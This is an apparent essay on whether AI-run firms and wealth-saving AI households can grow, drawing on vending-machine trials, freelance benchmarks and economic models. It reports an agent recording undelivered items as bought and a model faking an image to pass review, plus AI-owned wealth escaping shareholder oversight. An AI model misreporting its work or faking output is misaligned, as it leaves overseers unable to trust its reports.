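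Asked about the vending machine a year on, Petersson told *Fortune*, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He runs the company that built the system, so he isn't neutral, but the shift from losses to profit is hard to dismiss.

The shop counts as an AI-run firm here, even though people stock the shelves. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that the agents running seven such machines, in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, decide what to stock, what to charge and where to buy. When an agent asks for help with ordering or restocking, Andon Labs may provide it for a fee, so the business pays for at least some of the human labour.

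The shop has advantages that most businesses lack. Its customers already worked in the building, and they found an AI shopkeeper amusing enough to make special requests. Anthropic makes the model that runs it, while an independent owner would have to buy the computing at market prices. Even so, the shop is a small example of AI below human level earning a surplus in trade, since the models that made it profitable were well below human level in management, let alone in all work. This is consistent with the first premise of the smallness claim, that such an AI earns less than its rivals, because the shop had no direct rival in the building.

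In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses, a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Neither had made a profit at last report. An AI called Luna runs the store and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, which protects the workers but also means Luna does not bear all the risks of an employer. At the café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. The café passed a Swedish labour inspection.

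Both have to pay wages, so they need far more sales than a vending machine to cover their costs, and they involve more kinds of work. Lichtenberg quotes Petersson as saying that agents perform better the simpler the operation is. The magazine's own trial had a similar result. About 25 of its journalists asked an Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo turned down their requests for firearms and marijuana and saw through a forged letter from the hotel, but the volume of requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything in a rush the night before, and the goods only just arrived in time.

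Petersson estimates that AI can already run a vending-machine company, and that it will be able to run something like Walmart in about two years and a health-care business in about five. The café and the store are the only evidence so far on whether AI can move from vending machines to something like Walmart, and both are far smaller than Walmart. Shops and cafés opened by people also often lose money in their first months, so the losses at these two don't prove that the agents are bad managers.

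### Taking over an existing firm

Skyfall AI buys existing businesses for its AI to run instead of starting new ones. Its system, Steve-001, is a network of agents that runs three small digital businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the first results, from November. Monthly revenue at one business had risen by 127.7%. At another it was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought the business, and the third was too new to assess.

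It is unclear whether the first figure reflects good management. If it does, it would be the most impressive result in any of these trials. Skyfall supplied the numbers itself, before it launched the product. They measure revenue, which a business can easily raise by advertising at a loss, as Claude's funeral-programme business did. A new owner also often brings in fresh money and attention, and nobody ran a similar firm under a human manager for comparison. Steve works under a human owner who sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, so these firms are somewhere between AI-run firms and human-run firms that use a lot of AI.

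Stanciuc also describes a failure that a human manager would probably have stopped quickly. During a routine website update, a marketing agent gave the job to an engineering agent, and the two kept passing it back and forth. One of them lacked the access needed to make the change. Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent now settles such disputes.

An AI agent can take over a business and still fail to earn money. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which an agent took charge of GutCheck, a simple iPhone app, with $350, a computer and the instruction to grow the business as much as possible. In 24 hours, the app went from 61 users to 66 and made no new revenue. The agent improved the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach more people. The trial lost $447. Only about $100 of that came from the agent's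 accounts, so most of the rest was presumably spent on computing.

GutCheck was nominally a going concern, but it had hardly any customers. This suggests sorting the results by whether the agent had to find its own customers, rather than by whether the business was simulated or real, or founded or bought. Agents have made money where customers came anyway and the job was to serve them well, as with the simulated vending machine and the office shop, and have lost money where they had to find customers themselves. Skyfall's firms had customers from the start, and their mixed results so far fit this pattern loosely.

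This would also explain why the simulation is a poor guide to how well an agent can found a firm. In Vending-Bench 2, a formula determines demand, so an agent that sets sensible prices and keeps its machine full will make sales. The skills that raise its score, such as haggling and careful record-keeping, are of little use to a business that nobody has heard of. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in the simulation but made 11 of the 12 sales in MMM-Bench.

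The pattern rests on few cases, and how long each business ran might also explain it. The trials that began without customers lasted one to three days, while the office shop had months to recover from its early mistakes. A year-long version of MMM-Bench would help show whether agents with more time learn to find customers or just lose more money.

If the pattern holds, it favours firms that already have regular customers when their owners hand them over to an AI. Today's models might keep such a business profitable if the work is simple enough. An AI household that starts with a few thousand dollars would have to buy a business like this first. Founding one instead would quickly use up its money. At the average rate of loss in MMM-Bench, $1,000 would last less than three weeks, and considerably less if the household also paid for computing.

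### How human founders compare

None of the real trials had people start businesses under the same conditions, so it is hard to tell how far the agents fell short of human level. Human founders often fail too. In official US statistics, about a fifth of new businesses close within a year and about half within five years, and many of those that survive take longer than a year to make a profit. Few people could come up with a business and make it profitable within a few days, without help or calls to potential customers. One might therefore expect competent people to do about as badly as the agents in MMM-Bench, where all 15 businesses lost money.

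Existing direct comparisons between AI and people have mixed results. In the original Vending-Bench, an easier test than the current version, the human baseline was $844, while the best models made thousands of dollars, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. In late 2025, Skyfall had people and AI agents play Mini Amusement Parks, a theme park simulation, and the people did several times better than agents based on the leading models. Running a theme park requires planning a layout and investing ahead of demand, while running a vending machine mostly involves keeping it stocked at sensible prices. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the measured gap is probably out of date.

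Fifteen businesses are also too few to rule out occasional success. If one in ten AI-founded firms made a profit in its first few days, a trial of 15 would still find none about a fifth of the time. Occasional success might be enough, because an AI can attempt far more businesses than a human founder can. The average MMM-Bench business lost $183, and Bottleneck Labs' agents each used about $400 of computing over a similar period. At those rates, if one business in a hundred succeeded, it would have to earn about $58,000 to make up for the other 99. If the cost of computing for the same work fell 13-fold, as the cost of a fixed level of AI performance recently did in a year, the successful business would need to earn about $21,000. Most of that would cover advertising and other business costs, which cheaper computing doesn't reduce.

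## Why missing skills hold a firm without people back

The AI founders in these trials found hardly any customers, so the rest of their work earned little or nothing. Their failure illustrates the strongest argument for the smallness claim. Most output depends on many steps, and a firm that bars people from all of them is limited by its AI's worst skill, while a rival can give each step to a person or an AI, whichever does it better.

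### The O-ring model

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) expresses this idea as a formula. The title refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, a machine with thousands of components. Kremer also mentions companies that fail because of bad marketing despite excellent design, manufacturing and accounting.

Expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

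Here n is the number of tasks, k is capital, α determines how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Each q is the quality of the work on one task. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who gets the task right 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or one who always reduces its value by 5%.

Because the qualities multiply, extra workers cannot make up for poor ones. In Korinek's formula, they can.

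| Reliability at each step | Ten steps all succeed | Fifty steps all succeed | Longest chain with at least even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 692 steps |

Once each step in a process is highly reliable, small further gains in reliability bring large gains in output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same point about language models, finding that when accuracy per step is high, a slight improvement greatly lengthens the tasks a model can finish. Suppose that a firm with a fifty-step process breaks even when half its products come out right. If each step is 97% reliable, only 22% of products come out right and the firm goes bankrupt. It breaks even at 98.6% reliability, and at 99.5%, 78% of products come out right. This supports the claim that AI-run firms will stay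 small until AI is close to human level, but weakens it for the final period before that point, when such firms could grow suddenly, with little warning from their size a year earlier.

A firm with unreliable workers can stay in business if it pays them little enough. In Kremer's equilibrium, wages are proportional to q raised to the power n/(1−α), where q is the workers' reliability, n is the number of steps in the process and α is capital's share of output. If α is a third, a firm whose workers are 95% reliable can compete with one whose workers are 99% reliable if its labour costs 54% as much in a ten-step process, or about 5% as much in a fifty-step one. An AI agent that runs on $2 a day would easily be cheap enough to compete with American office workers, though the formula leaves out wasted materials and angry customers. But if AI lacks a skill that one step requires, its q for that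 step is zero, and the firm produces nothing however cheap the AI is.

Kremer's basic version also assumes that nobody catches mistakes. If a firm notices every failed step and retries it once, the reliability of each step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and a fifty-step process succeeds 88% of the time instead of 8%. If it notices only half its failures, the process succeeds 26% of the time. So an AI's ability to judge its own work can matter as much as its skill at the task.

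### A rival that uses both

Suppose that a product takes ten steps. AI is better than people at nine of them and bad at the tenth.

| Who does the work | Reliability on each of nine steps | Reliability on the tenth | Whole product succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 99% | 30% | 27% |
| People only | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| AI for nine steps, a person for the tenth | 99% | 95% | 87% |

The AI-only firm loses even to the firm that uses no AI. Its main competitor is the mixed firm, which can rent the same AI, so it does equally well on nine steps and much better on the tenth.

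This disadvantage grows as AI gets better at the nine steps. If AI were 80% reliable at each of them, adding a person for the tenth step would raise the success rate by 9 percentage points. At 99%, adding a person raises it by 59 points. The tenth step is a bottleneck task, one that output depends on and that AI cannot yet do well enough. Gans and Goldfarb add in *O-Ring Automation* that workers who hand some tasks to machines can spend more time on the others, which should help the mixed firm further.

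But involving a person adds work, so giving each step to whoever does it best can be a mistake. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps in which a person has to check AI's output before passing it to another person. If AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, the person checks only the last result.

For example, suppose that AI succeeds 98% of the time at the first and last of three steps and 90% of the time at the middle one. Each check takes a person ten minutes, and failed work goes back to the AI. If AI does all three steps in a chain, with one check at the end, the job takes about 12 minutes of human time. If a person does the middle step, it takes about 28 minutes, because the AI's first and last steps must be checked separately. The chain takes less time even though a person can do the middle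 step in eight minutes, while having AI do that step alone would take about eleven minutes of checking.

This narrows the mixed firm's advantage wherever steps AI does badly fall between steps it does well. Demirer and colleagues find signs of this effect in data on real work, where people are more likely to use AI for a given kind of step if they also use it for the neighbouring steps. In their model, better AI may change little until it is reliable enough to make longer chains worthwhile, and then the firm reorganises all at once.

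A firm without people would still have no person to check the finished work. Kremer also finds that when production happens in stages, the best workers belong in the last ones, because a mistake there ruins more valuable work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. The cheapest way to beat a firm without people may therefore be to copy it and hire one skilled person to inspect the finished work.

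But the mixed firm may be slow to appear. *Workflows and Automation* finds that automating the first few tasks in a closely linked group can add almost nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs argue in *Transformative AI and Firms* that new firms have an opening because existing companies are expensive to redesign. Either an AI-run firm or a new human-run firm could use that opening.

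### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of how far AI is from matching professionals on whole commercial projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average one took 29 hours and cost $633. Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's. The AI succeeds if a majority conclude that its work meets the brief as well as the professional's does and that a reasonable client would accept it.

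In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 17.9% for the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the progress since 2025 comes from better equipment, as the Center for AI Safety now gives agents more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises their work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out.

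The score has risen about 16-fold in 13 months, and more than doubled between two versions of one model. That looks like the sudden improvement the O-ring arithmetic predicts, but if each project were a chain of equally reliable steps, longer projects would also fail more often. The Center for AI Safety instead found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. AI could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but it could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. This suggests that missing skills cause more of the failures than accumulated small errors do. That helps the case for AI-run firms, because a firm can hire someone with a specific missing skill more easily than it can fix unreliability everywhere.

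A 41.3% success rate might be enough to make money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If an agent spent that much on every project and received the average price of $633 for each success, it would break even at a success rate of 24%. Fable 5 would have lost money, while Fable 5.2 would make a profit. On a typical $200 project, though, the agent would need to succeed 75% of the time to break even.

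A real freelancer also has to know which work is good enough to send. An agent that delivered everything would disappoint almost six clients in ten and soon have no clients. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge had accepted every good project, about two-thirds of the projects it accepted would have been bad. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, which didn't match its 3D model. The judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D model to notice.

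Running a firm also takes much more than finishing projects. In the index, someone has already found the client, agreed the price and written the brief. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to clients, working in a team or waiting to see results (as in improving a website's search ranking), all of which managers do. An AI that scored 100% could therefore still be a poor manager. Good managers might also score badly, since few people who run design agencies can draw floor plans.

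### Hiring people for the missing steps

The O-ring argument is strong against firms without people, but an AI-run firm can hire people, as Luna did for its store in San Francisco. If the AI can find the steps it does badly, hire someone for each and tell whether they have done the work properly, it needs to match or nearly match people only in management.

The model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) helps explain how such a firm might work. In it, production involves problems of varying difficulty. Less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people. If AI is only as knowledgeable as the routine workers, the best human experts switch to helping AI. If AI is as knowledgeable as the experts, it helps the least knowledgeable people.

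The weaker kind of AI could run a firm rather than work at the bottom of one run by people, because a manager doesn't need to know the most. Chief executives routinely pay lawyers who know more law than they do, and an AI manager could do the same. But it would have to recognise when it needed help. In the model, an agent who can't solve a problem knows to ask. The agents in the Remote Labor Index often don't; the Center for AI Safety found them too optimistic about their own work.

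The AI founders' losses are weak evidence about this kind of firm, because MMM-Bench banned human help. A hired salesperson might have found the customers that the agents couldn't, although $1,000 would not have paid one for long.

**Judgement about demand** is the hardest skill to hire. An AI can pay for market research, but it must still decide whether to believe the research and what to sell. If it leaves those decisions to an employee, the employee is running the firm.

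**Trust** is easier to buy. An AI-run firm can hire people to meet customers, and an owner can guarantee its debts, as Andon Labs guarantees the pay of Luna's staff. Lenders and large customers will also want to know who will put things right if the AI makes a serious mistake.

**Liability and legal signatures** require people almost everywhere. Delaware, where many American companies register, allows only natural persons to be directors of a corporation, and British law requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. An owner can fill this role with little effort. The requirement is a bigger problem for an AI household, because whoever signs on its behalf may be able to take the assets. Licensed professionals can also slow a firm down, since an engineer who could lose a licence over a bad drawing will want to read each drawing before signing it, which limits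 how many the firm can sell.

**Resistance to being cheated** becomes more important as a firm takes on employees and suppliers, since any of them might cheat it. A trick that works on one copy of an AI will probably work on all of them, so a cheat can reuse it at every branch. Agents have become harder to fool since Claudius sold its tungsten cubes, but people have more reason to look for tricks when there is more to steal.

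Weak management does more harm in a large firm. Kremer cites earlier models in which a manager's skill multiplies the output of everyone below. Suppose a small business sells $1 million of goods a year and spends $900,000, including $150,000 on its manager. An AI manager that costs almost nothing but reduces sales by 20% would still make a profit of $50,000, half of what the human manager made. In a firm ten times as large, whose manager earns $300,000, the same 20% drop would turn a $1 million profit into a $700,000 loss. AI managers below human level should therefore be viable first in very small businesses, where the manager's pay is a large part of the costs, although the small business in this example would still earn more with a human manager.

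### Copies, shared memory and speed

AI firms may have advantages that make up for weak management. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which AIs do all the work and management. It could copy its best engineer a million times, or replace Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of one chief executive. The copies could pool everything they learned in a central AI, which would make new specialised copies of itself. Patel assumes AIs that "can do basically anything any human can do", and he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Some of these advantages would exist well before AI reaches human level.

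**Copying** an AI doesn't fix its weak skills, because every copy has the same weaknesses. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas Kremer assumes that workers' mistakes are independent. In a chain of a hundred shops, human managers will have set some bad prices at any time, but copies of one AI could all set the same bad price at once. If an AI already runs one business profitably, though, copying it lets the firm open more without finding and training more managers. The firm would still have to hire more people for the steps AI can't do.

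**Attention** is probably the advantage that depends least on matching human skill. The human chief executive of a large company sees only summaries of its work, while copies of an AI could read every contract and customer complaint. Even a mediocre reader helps if it reads everything. An auditor who checks 5% of invoices and catches 95% of the errors in them finds fewer than one in twenty of all errors. An AI that reads every invoice and catches only half the errors finds about ten times as many, though someone has to deal with its false alarms.

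**Shared memory** works in a limited form today, since copies can consult the same records. In Patel's version, the central AI also absorbs the copies' experience into its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Chatterji and colleagues note that machines can pass on skills by copying weights, even when neither they nor people can explain those skills. But skills stored in the weights help every firm that uses the model. If all firms can get the same AI, the differences between them may come from each firm's own data, and a new AI-run firm has almost none.

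**Speed** helps only where the firm isn't waiting for someone else. If half the time it takes to fill an order is spent waiting for suppliers and customers, an AI that does everything else instantly only halves the delivery time. Speed matters more in work such as trading or software, and when an agent uses the time it saves to check and repeat its own work.

**Evolution** may be the most useful advantage for an AI with poor judgement, because the AI wouldn't need to know in advance which business ideas were good. It could try many, close the businesses that failed and copy the whole of any that worked. Human firms can't copy themselves reliably because they consist of people. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, and the AI-run firm could repeat that success in ten cities, each branch would need to earn only a tenth of the earlier $58,000, plus the cost of opening it.

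Human-run rivals can also use most of these advantages. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents, and any company that rents it can use those agents under a human chief executive. The rival falls behind only where the person at the top limits the firm, for example by taking a week to approve a decision that an AI makes in a minute, or by being unable to run a hundred new branches at once. An owner who removes that person gives up much of the ability to check what the firm is doing. Patel expects that the AIs running such a firm will know everything about it, while its shareholders will know "roughly nothing".

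## How saving and compounding change shares of wealth

An AI household that earns lower returns than other households can still increase its share of wealth if it saves enough. How long it would take to become large depends on its starting wealth, its return and how much of that return it reinvests.

### The growth gap

If a household lives off its capital, earns a return r on its wealth and reinvests a share s of that income, its wealth grows at the rate

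g = s × r

A household that earns 8% and reinvests half of it therefore grows by 4% a year. Now let A be the wealth of an AI household and H the wealth of everyone else. If they grow at constant rates g_A and g_H, the growth gap is d = g_A − g_H, and after t years

A(t)/H(t) = A(0)/H(0) × e^(dt)

Growth that both sides share cancels out, so a boom that lifts everyone equally leaves the ratio where it was. Taking logarithms gives the time needed to reach any target:

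t = ln(target ratio ÷ starting ratio) ÷ d

If an AI household has 1% of the world's wealth, the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's is 1 to 99. The table assumes total household wealth of $560 trillion, in line with UBS's estimate.

| Starting wealth | Years to reach 1% at a gap of 5 points a year | At 30 points | At 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 449 | 75 | 22 |
| $1 million | 311 | 52 | 16 |
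| $1 billion | 173 | 29 | 8.6 |
| $100 billion | 81 | 13 | 4.0 |

Growth compounds continuously here, so if the AI's wealth grows 100 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, the ratio of its wealth to theirs is multiplied by 2.7 each year. With a gap of 30 points, the ratio is multiplied by 1.35.

The gap affects the wait much more than the stake does. Doubling the gap halves the wait, while doubling the stake shortens a 173-year wait by 14 years at a gap of 5 points, and saves about eight months at a gap of 100. A larger gap would also give people less warning. Going from 0.1% of world wealth to 1% takes 46 years at a gap of 5 points and 28 months at 100.

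The time left before AI reaches human level is very uncertain. In a 2023 discussion, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063. Parity in all work could come later. If Cotra's date is right, an AI household with $1 billion today would need a gap of about 86 points to reach 1% in time, and one with $100 billion would need about 40 points. If Erdil's date is right, the household with $1 billion would need about 23 points. If Kokotajlo's date is right, no plausible gap would be enough for either household.

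Even a gap of 23 points is large. UBS reports that billionaires' wealth rose by nearly 25% in the year to April 2026, while total household wealth grew by 10.8% in 2025. The periods don't quite match, but the gap was about 12 points in an exceptionally good year, and part of it arose because the count included 383 more billionaires.

### Holding an index fund

The first premise of the smallness claim is that an AI below human level earns less than its rivals. This is plausible for an AI that runs a business, but it fails for an AI household, which can buy an index fund instead. The fund holds shares in all the companies on a list such as the S&P 500, and the household earns the same return as any person who owns it. Even an agent that can't find a customer for its website could do this, provided that nobody tricked it out of its shares.

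Such a household would also need very little upkeep, since it could switch its AI on once a year to check the account.

A dollar put into US shares in 1900 had grown to $3,296 by the end of 2025, after inflation (UBS 2026). That is 6.6% a year, compared with 1.6% for bonds (Cheesley 2026). But the United States was an unusually successful market. Shares worldwide have returned only 3.5% a year after inflation this century, according to Paul Marsh of the London Business School, quoted by Funds Society.

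UBS estimates that total household wealth also grew, by 4.2% in 2023 and 4.6% in 2024. From 2023 through 2025, growth averaged about 3.5% a year after US inflation. An AI household that earned Marsh's 3.5% and reinvested all of it would have kept its share. If it earned the long-run American return, its wealth would grow about 3 percentage points a year faster than total household wealth, and $1 billion would take nearly three centuries to become 1% of the total.

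A rough calculation for the whole economy gives a similar answer. Suppose the AI household earns the average return and spends almost nothing. Everyone else earns that return too, adds wages and subtracts what they consume. The AI therefore outgrows them only if they consume more than their wages:

d = (consumption − wages) ÷ wealth

Wages make up about 60% to 70% of world output, and the world consumes about three-quarters of what it produces and invests the rest. Consumption therefore exceeds wages by 5% to 15% of output, or about $6 trillion to $18 trillion a year. Divided by $560 trillion of wealth, this is a gap of 1 to 3 percentage points a year. Saving everything gives the AI a small advantage because people, taken together, already save a lot.

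Small investors may also miss some of the best returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Rich investors can buy into these firms early, but an AI household with $1 million in an index fund mostly has to wait until they go public.

An AI household can thus keep its share of wealth without any skill, but a gap of 30 points would require it to run businesses or trade much better than other investors, where its weaknesses matter again. For a household that sticks to index funds, the obstacles are its starting wealth and the time available. If it started with 1% of the world's wealth, it wouldn't need a gap.

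### Why patient owners don't already own everything

Even a gap of 1 percentage point would eventually give the most patient owners nearly all the world's wealth. That hasn't happened, though people have been saving for thousands of years. In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested why it hasn't, and why it might once machines can think.

Christiano starts with a deliberately naive model. In it, the world makes next year's resources out of this year's, and whoever controls a resource also controls what it produces. Some owners spend part of their resources, while others reinvest everything. The spenders' share shrinks until those who reinvest have almost everything, and after that the shares stay fixed. Christiano treats values, rather than individuals, as the owners, so a fortune that passes from a miser to a generous daughter counts as having a new owner.

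This model fails as a description of history, Christiano argues, because the world's most important resource is people, whom no owner can manufacture or fully control. Owners lose ground in four ways:

- Most output goes to workers as wages, so someone with 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of its output.
- Parents and teachers have limited influence over what the next generation wants.
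- Governments tax large fortunes and sometimes confiscate them.
- Owners die, and their heirs and managers have somewhat different aims.

Machine intelligence could reverse all four. Someone who owned 1% of the machines would collect 1% of what machine labour earned. Owners could choose the goals of new machines, and a machine manager could run a fortune indefinitely or hand it to an exact copy. If machines gained political representation, they could also vote against redistribution. Christiano considered the argument plausible but far from certain.

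He was describing a world in which cheap machines have already pushed wages below subsistence, which would happen only after parity in all work. Before then, the four obstacles would disappear at different times, if at all. Succession could be the first, because an AI household doesn't age. But it might still have to switch to newer models to keep up with competitors, and a new model might have different goals, much as an heir does. Wages would be the last obstacle to disappear. As long as people do most of the world's work, they will keep saving part of their pay, and this new wealth dilutes the share of anyone who has only capital.

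Economic theory supports this emphasis on newcomers. In 1928, Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient households would end up with all the capital. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved this for an economy with a fixed set of households, where the most patient one owns all the capital after a finite time. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) studies an economy where new households keep arriving with no wealth. The most patient households may still end up with all the capital, or others may keep some of it. Public debt or a tax on wages can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

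The argument also depends on someone wanting to accumulate wealth without limit. When Patel interviewed Trammell and Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, Imas doubted that many people do. He thought the rich usually want admiration, so they eventually spend their money on things like libraries. Trammell replied that some people do seem to want unlimited wealth, but their wealth hasn't come to dominate because their heirs squandered it or their foundations spent it. Patel added that a few such owners would be enough if their wealth grew faster than everyone else's.

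Trammell's reply seems more convincing when applied to AI households than to people. Even if most AIs had no interest in wealth, those that saved would eventually hold most of the wealth under AI control. But the richest people already reinvest most of their income, so AI households would have little advantage over them in saving.

### Two centuries of compound interest

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend at 5% to young married tradesmen. He expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave the remaining £31,000 to grow for another hundred years, to £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of Franklin's time.

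According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*, Boston's fund had $391,000 after the first century and almost $5 million in 1990, while Philadelphia's had $172,350 in 1907 and $2 million in 1990. The funds fell short partly because the apprenticeship system declined, so the borrowers Franklin had in mind became scarce. The funds were also mismanaged. The American Philosophical Society's *Benjamin Franklin's Last Bet*, which introduces a history of the funds by Michael Meyer, describes them as "misused, neglected, and contested".

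An AI trustee would not have lost interest or died, but following Franklin's instructions faithfully would not have been enough. Boston gave up on the loans and bought shares, and it ended up with more than twice as much as Philadelphia. A trustee that lasts for centuries needs the judgement to know when to abandon the plan.

Franklin's funds would have shrunk relative to the US economy even if the scheme had worked perfectly. US output, measured in current dollars, grew by slightly more than 5% a year over those two centuries, as the population rose from about 4 million to about 250 million. The added people contributed to that growth and so would have reduced the funds' relative size, as Christiano's argument suggests.

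Patel suggests the Rockefellers would be trillionaires if they had been able to invest in the whole market and had left the money there. John D. Rockefeller had about $900 million in 1913. At the long-run return on US shares, with no taxes, spending or gifts, that would now be worth more than $30 trillion, or over 5% of the world's household wealth. But index funds for ordinary investors didn't exist until the 1970s. Patel points out that a small fraction of companies produced most of the gains, so an investor who missed them could easily have fallen behind.

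University endowments avoid the problem of heirs. Thomas Piketty, in the book to which Trammell's essay responds, found that the largest American endowments earned about 10% a year after inflation between 1980 and 2010, while the smallest earned about 6%. He argues that large funds earn more because they can pay for better managers and reach more kinds of investment. If the same is true of AI households, those that start small will also grow more slowly, and the table's assumption of the same gap for every stake is too favorable to them.

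American foundations face another limit, because the law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that earned 6.6% a year after inflation and spent 5% would grow by only 1.6%, much more slowly than total wealth has grown recently. Trammell notes that founders can largely avoid the rule, and some family trusts can last for generations without one.

Taxes matter most to households whose wealth grows slowly. A 2% annual tax on large fortunes would cancel most or all of the 1 to 3 percentage points of annual growth that a passive AI household gains by saving everything. If a $1 billion household's wealth grew 30 points a year faster than total wealth, the same tax would delay its growth by only about two years.

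**Theft** also does more damage the longer the process takes. Suppose that an AI household has a 2% chance each year of losing everything to thieves, hackers or a government that doesn't recognise its right to own anything. If it started with $1 billion, its chance of surviving long enough would be 3% at a gap of 5 points, where it needs 173 years, 56% at 30 points and 84% at 100. The real risk might be well above 2%, since AI agents still fall for tricks that would fool few people.

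### Which investors survive

Formal results show that saving can make up for an investor's bad judgement. This complicates economists' long-standing argument that markets weed out bad investors by transferring their money to good ones. If markets always did this, an AI with poor judgement would eventually lose its wealth, which would support the claim that AI-run firms and households will stay small.

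Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone saves at the same rate, investors who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all the wealth. This strategy, which gamblers call the Kelly rule, differs from seeking the highest expected return. For example, an investment that is equally likely to gain 150% or lose 80% each year has an expected return of 35%. But one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $50, so an AI that kept all its money in it would almost certainly go broke. The growth gap in the formula therefore has to be a gap in typical growth, not in expected returns.

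If nobody follows the Kelly rule, investors with inaccurate beliefs may do best. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let investors choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately drive out the rest. This result best supports the smallness claim, but it depends on equal patience.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give a formula that covers both patience and accuracy. Each investor has a survival index:

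survival index = ln β − I

Here β measures patience. In the simplest example, an investor spends a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period and invests the rest. The term I measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth, and is zero if they are exactly right. An investor whose index is lower than someone else's eventually loses everything.

Suppose that investors bet once a year on an event that has a 50% chance of happening.

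| Investor | Share of wealth spent each year | Believed chance of the event | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with accurate beliefs | 4% | 50% | −0.041 |
| Patient AI, somewhat wrong | 1% | 60% | −0.030 |
| Patient AI, badly wrong | 1% | 70% | −0.097 |

The AI with the 60% estimate beats the person, although its predictions are worse. It would still win with an estimate of up to about 62%, but the AI with the 70% estimate loses.

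This advantage depends on betting rarely. If the somewhat wrong AI made the same mistake every month, its errors would cost it about 24 points a year, far more than it gains from being patient. It could avoid this loss by holding an index fund. In the same example, market prices are an average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth, so an AI that accepts the market's odds neither gains nor loses from its own opinions. As accurate investors get richer, prices become more accurate.

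These results describe only what happens eventually, which could take a very long time. The somewhat wrong AI gains on the person by only 1 percentage point a year, and at that rate $1 billion would take more than 800 years to reach 1% of world wealth. The proofs also assume that the economy doesn't grow too fast, which might not hold with advanced AI.

They also require complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible future event. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that without complete markets, accurate investors can lose out. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes one case in which overoptimistic investors push prices up so far that accurate investors decide to spend more now and save less. The optimists then come to dominate the market. Real markets are incomplete, so an overconfident AI household might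 last longer than its accuracy warrants.

The survey cites work by Dutta and Radner on firms whose owners decide how much profit to withdraw. A firm that maximises the expected value of those payments keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. An AI-run firm that maximised this value would therefore not be the kind that survives longest.

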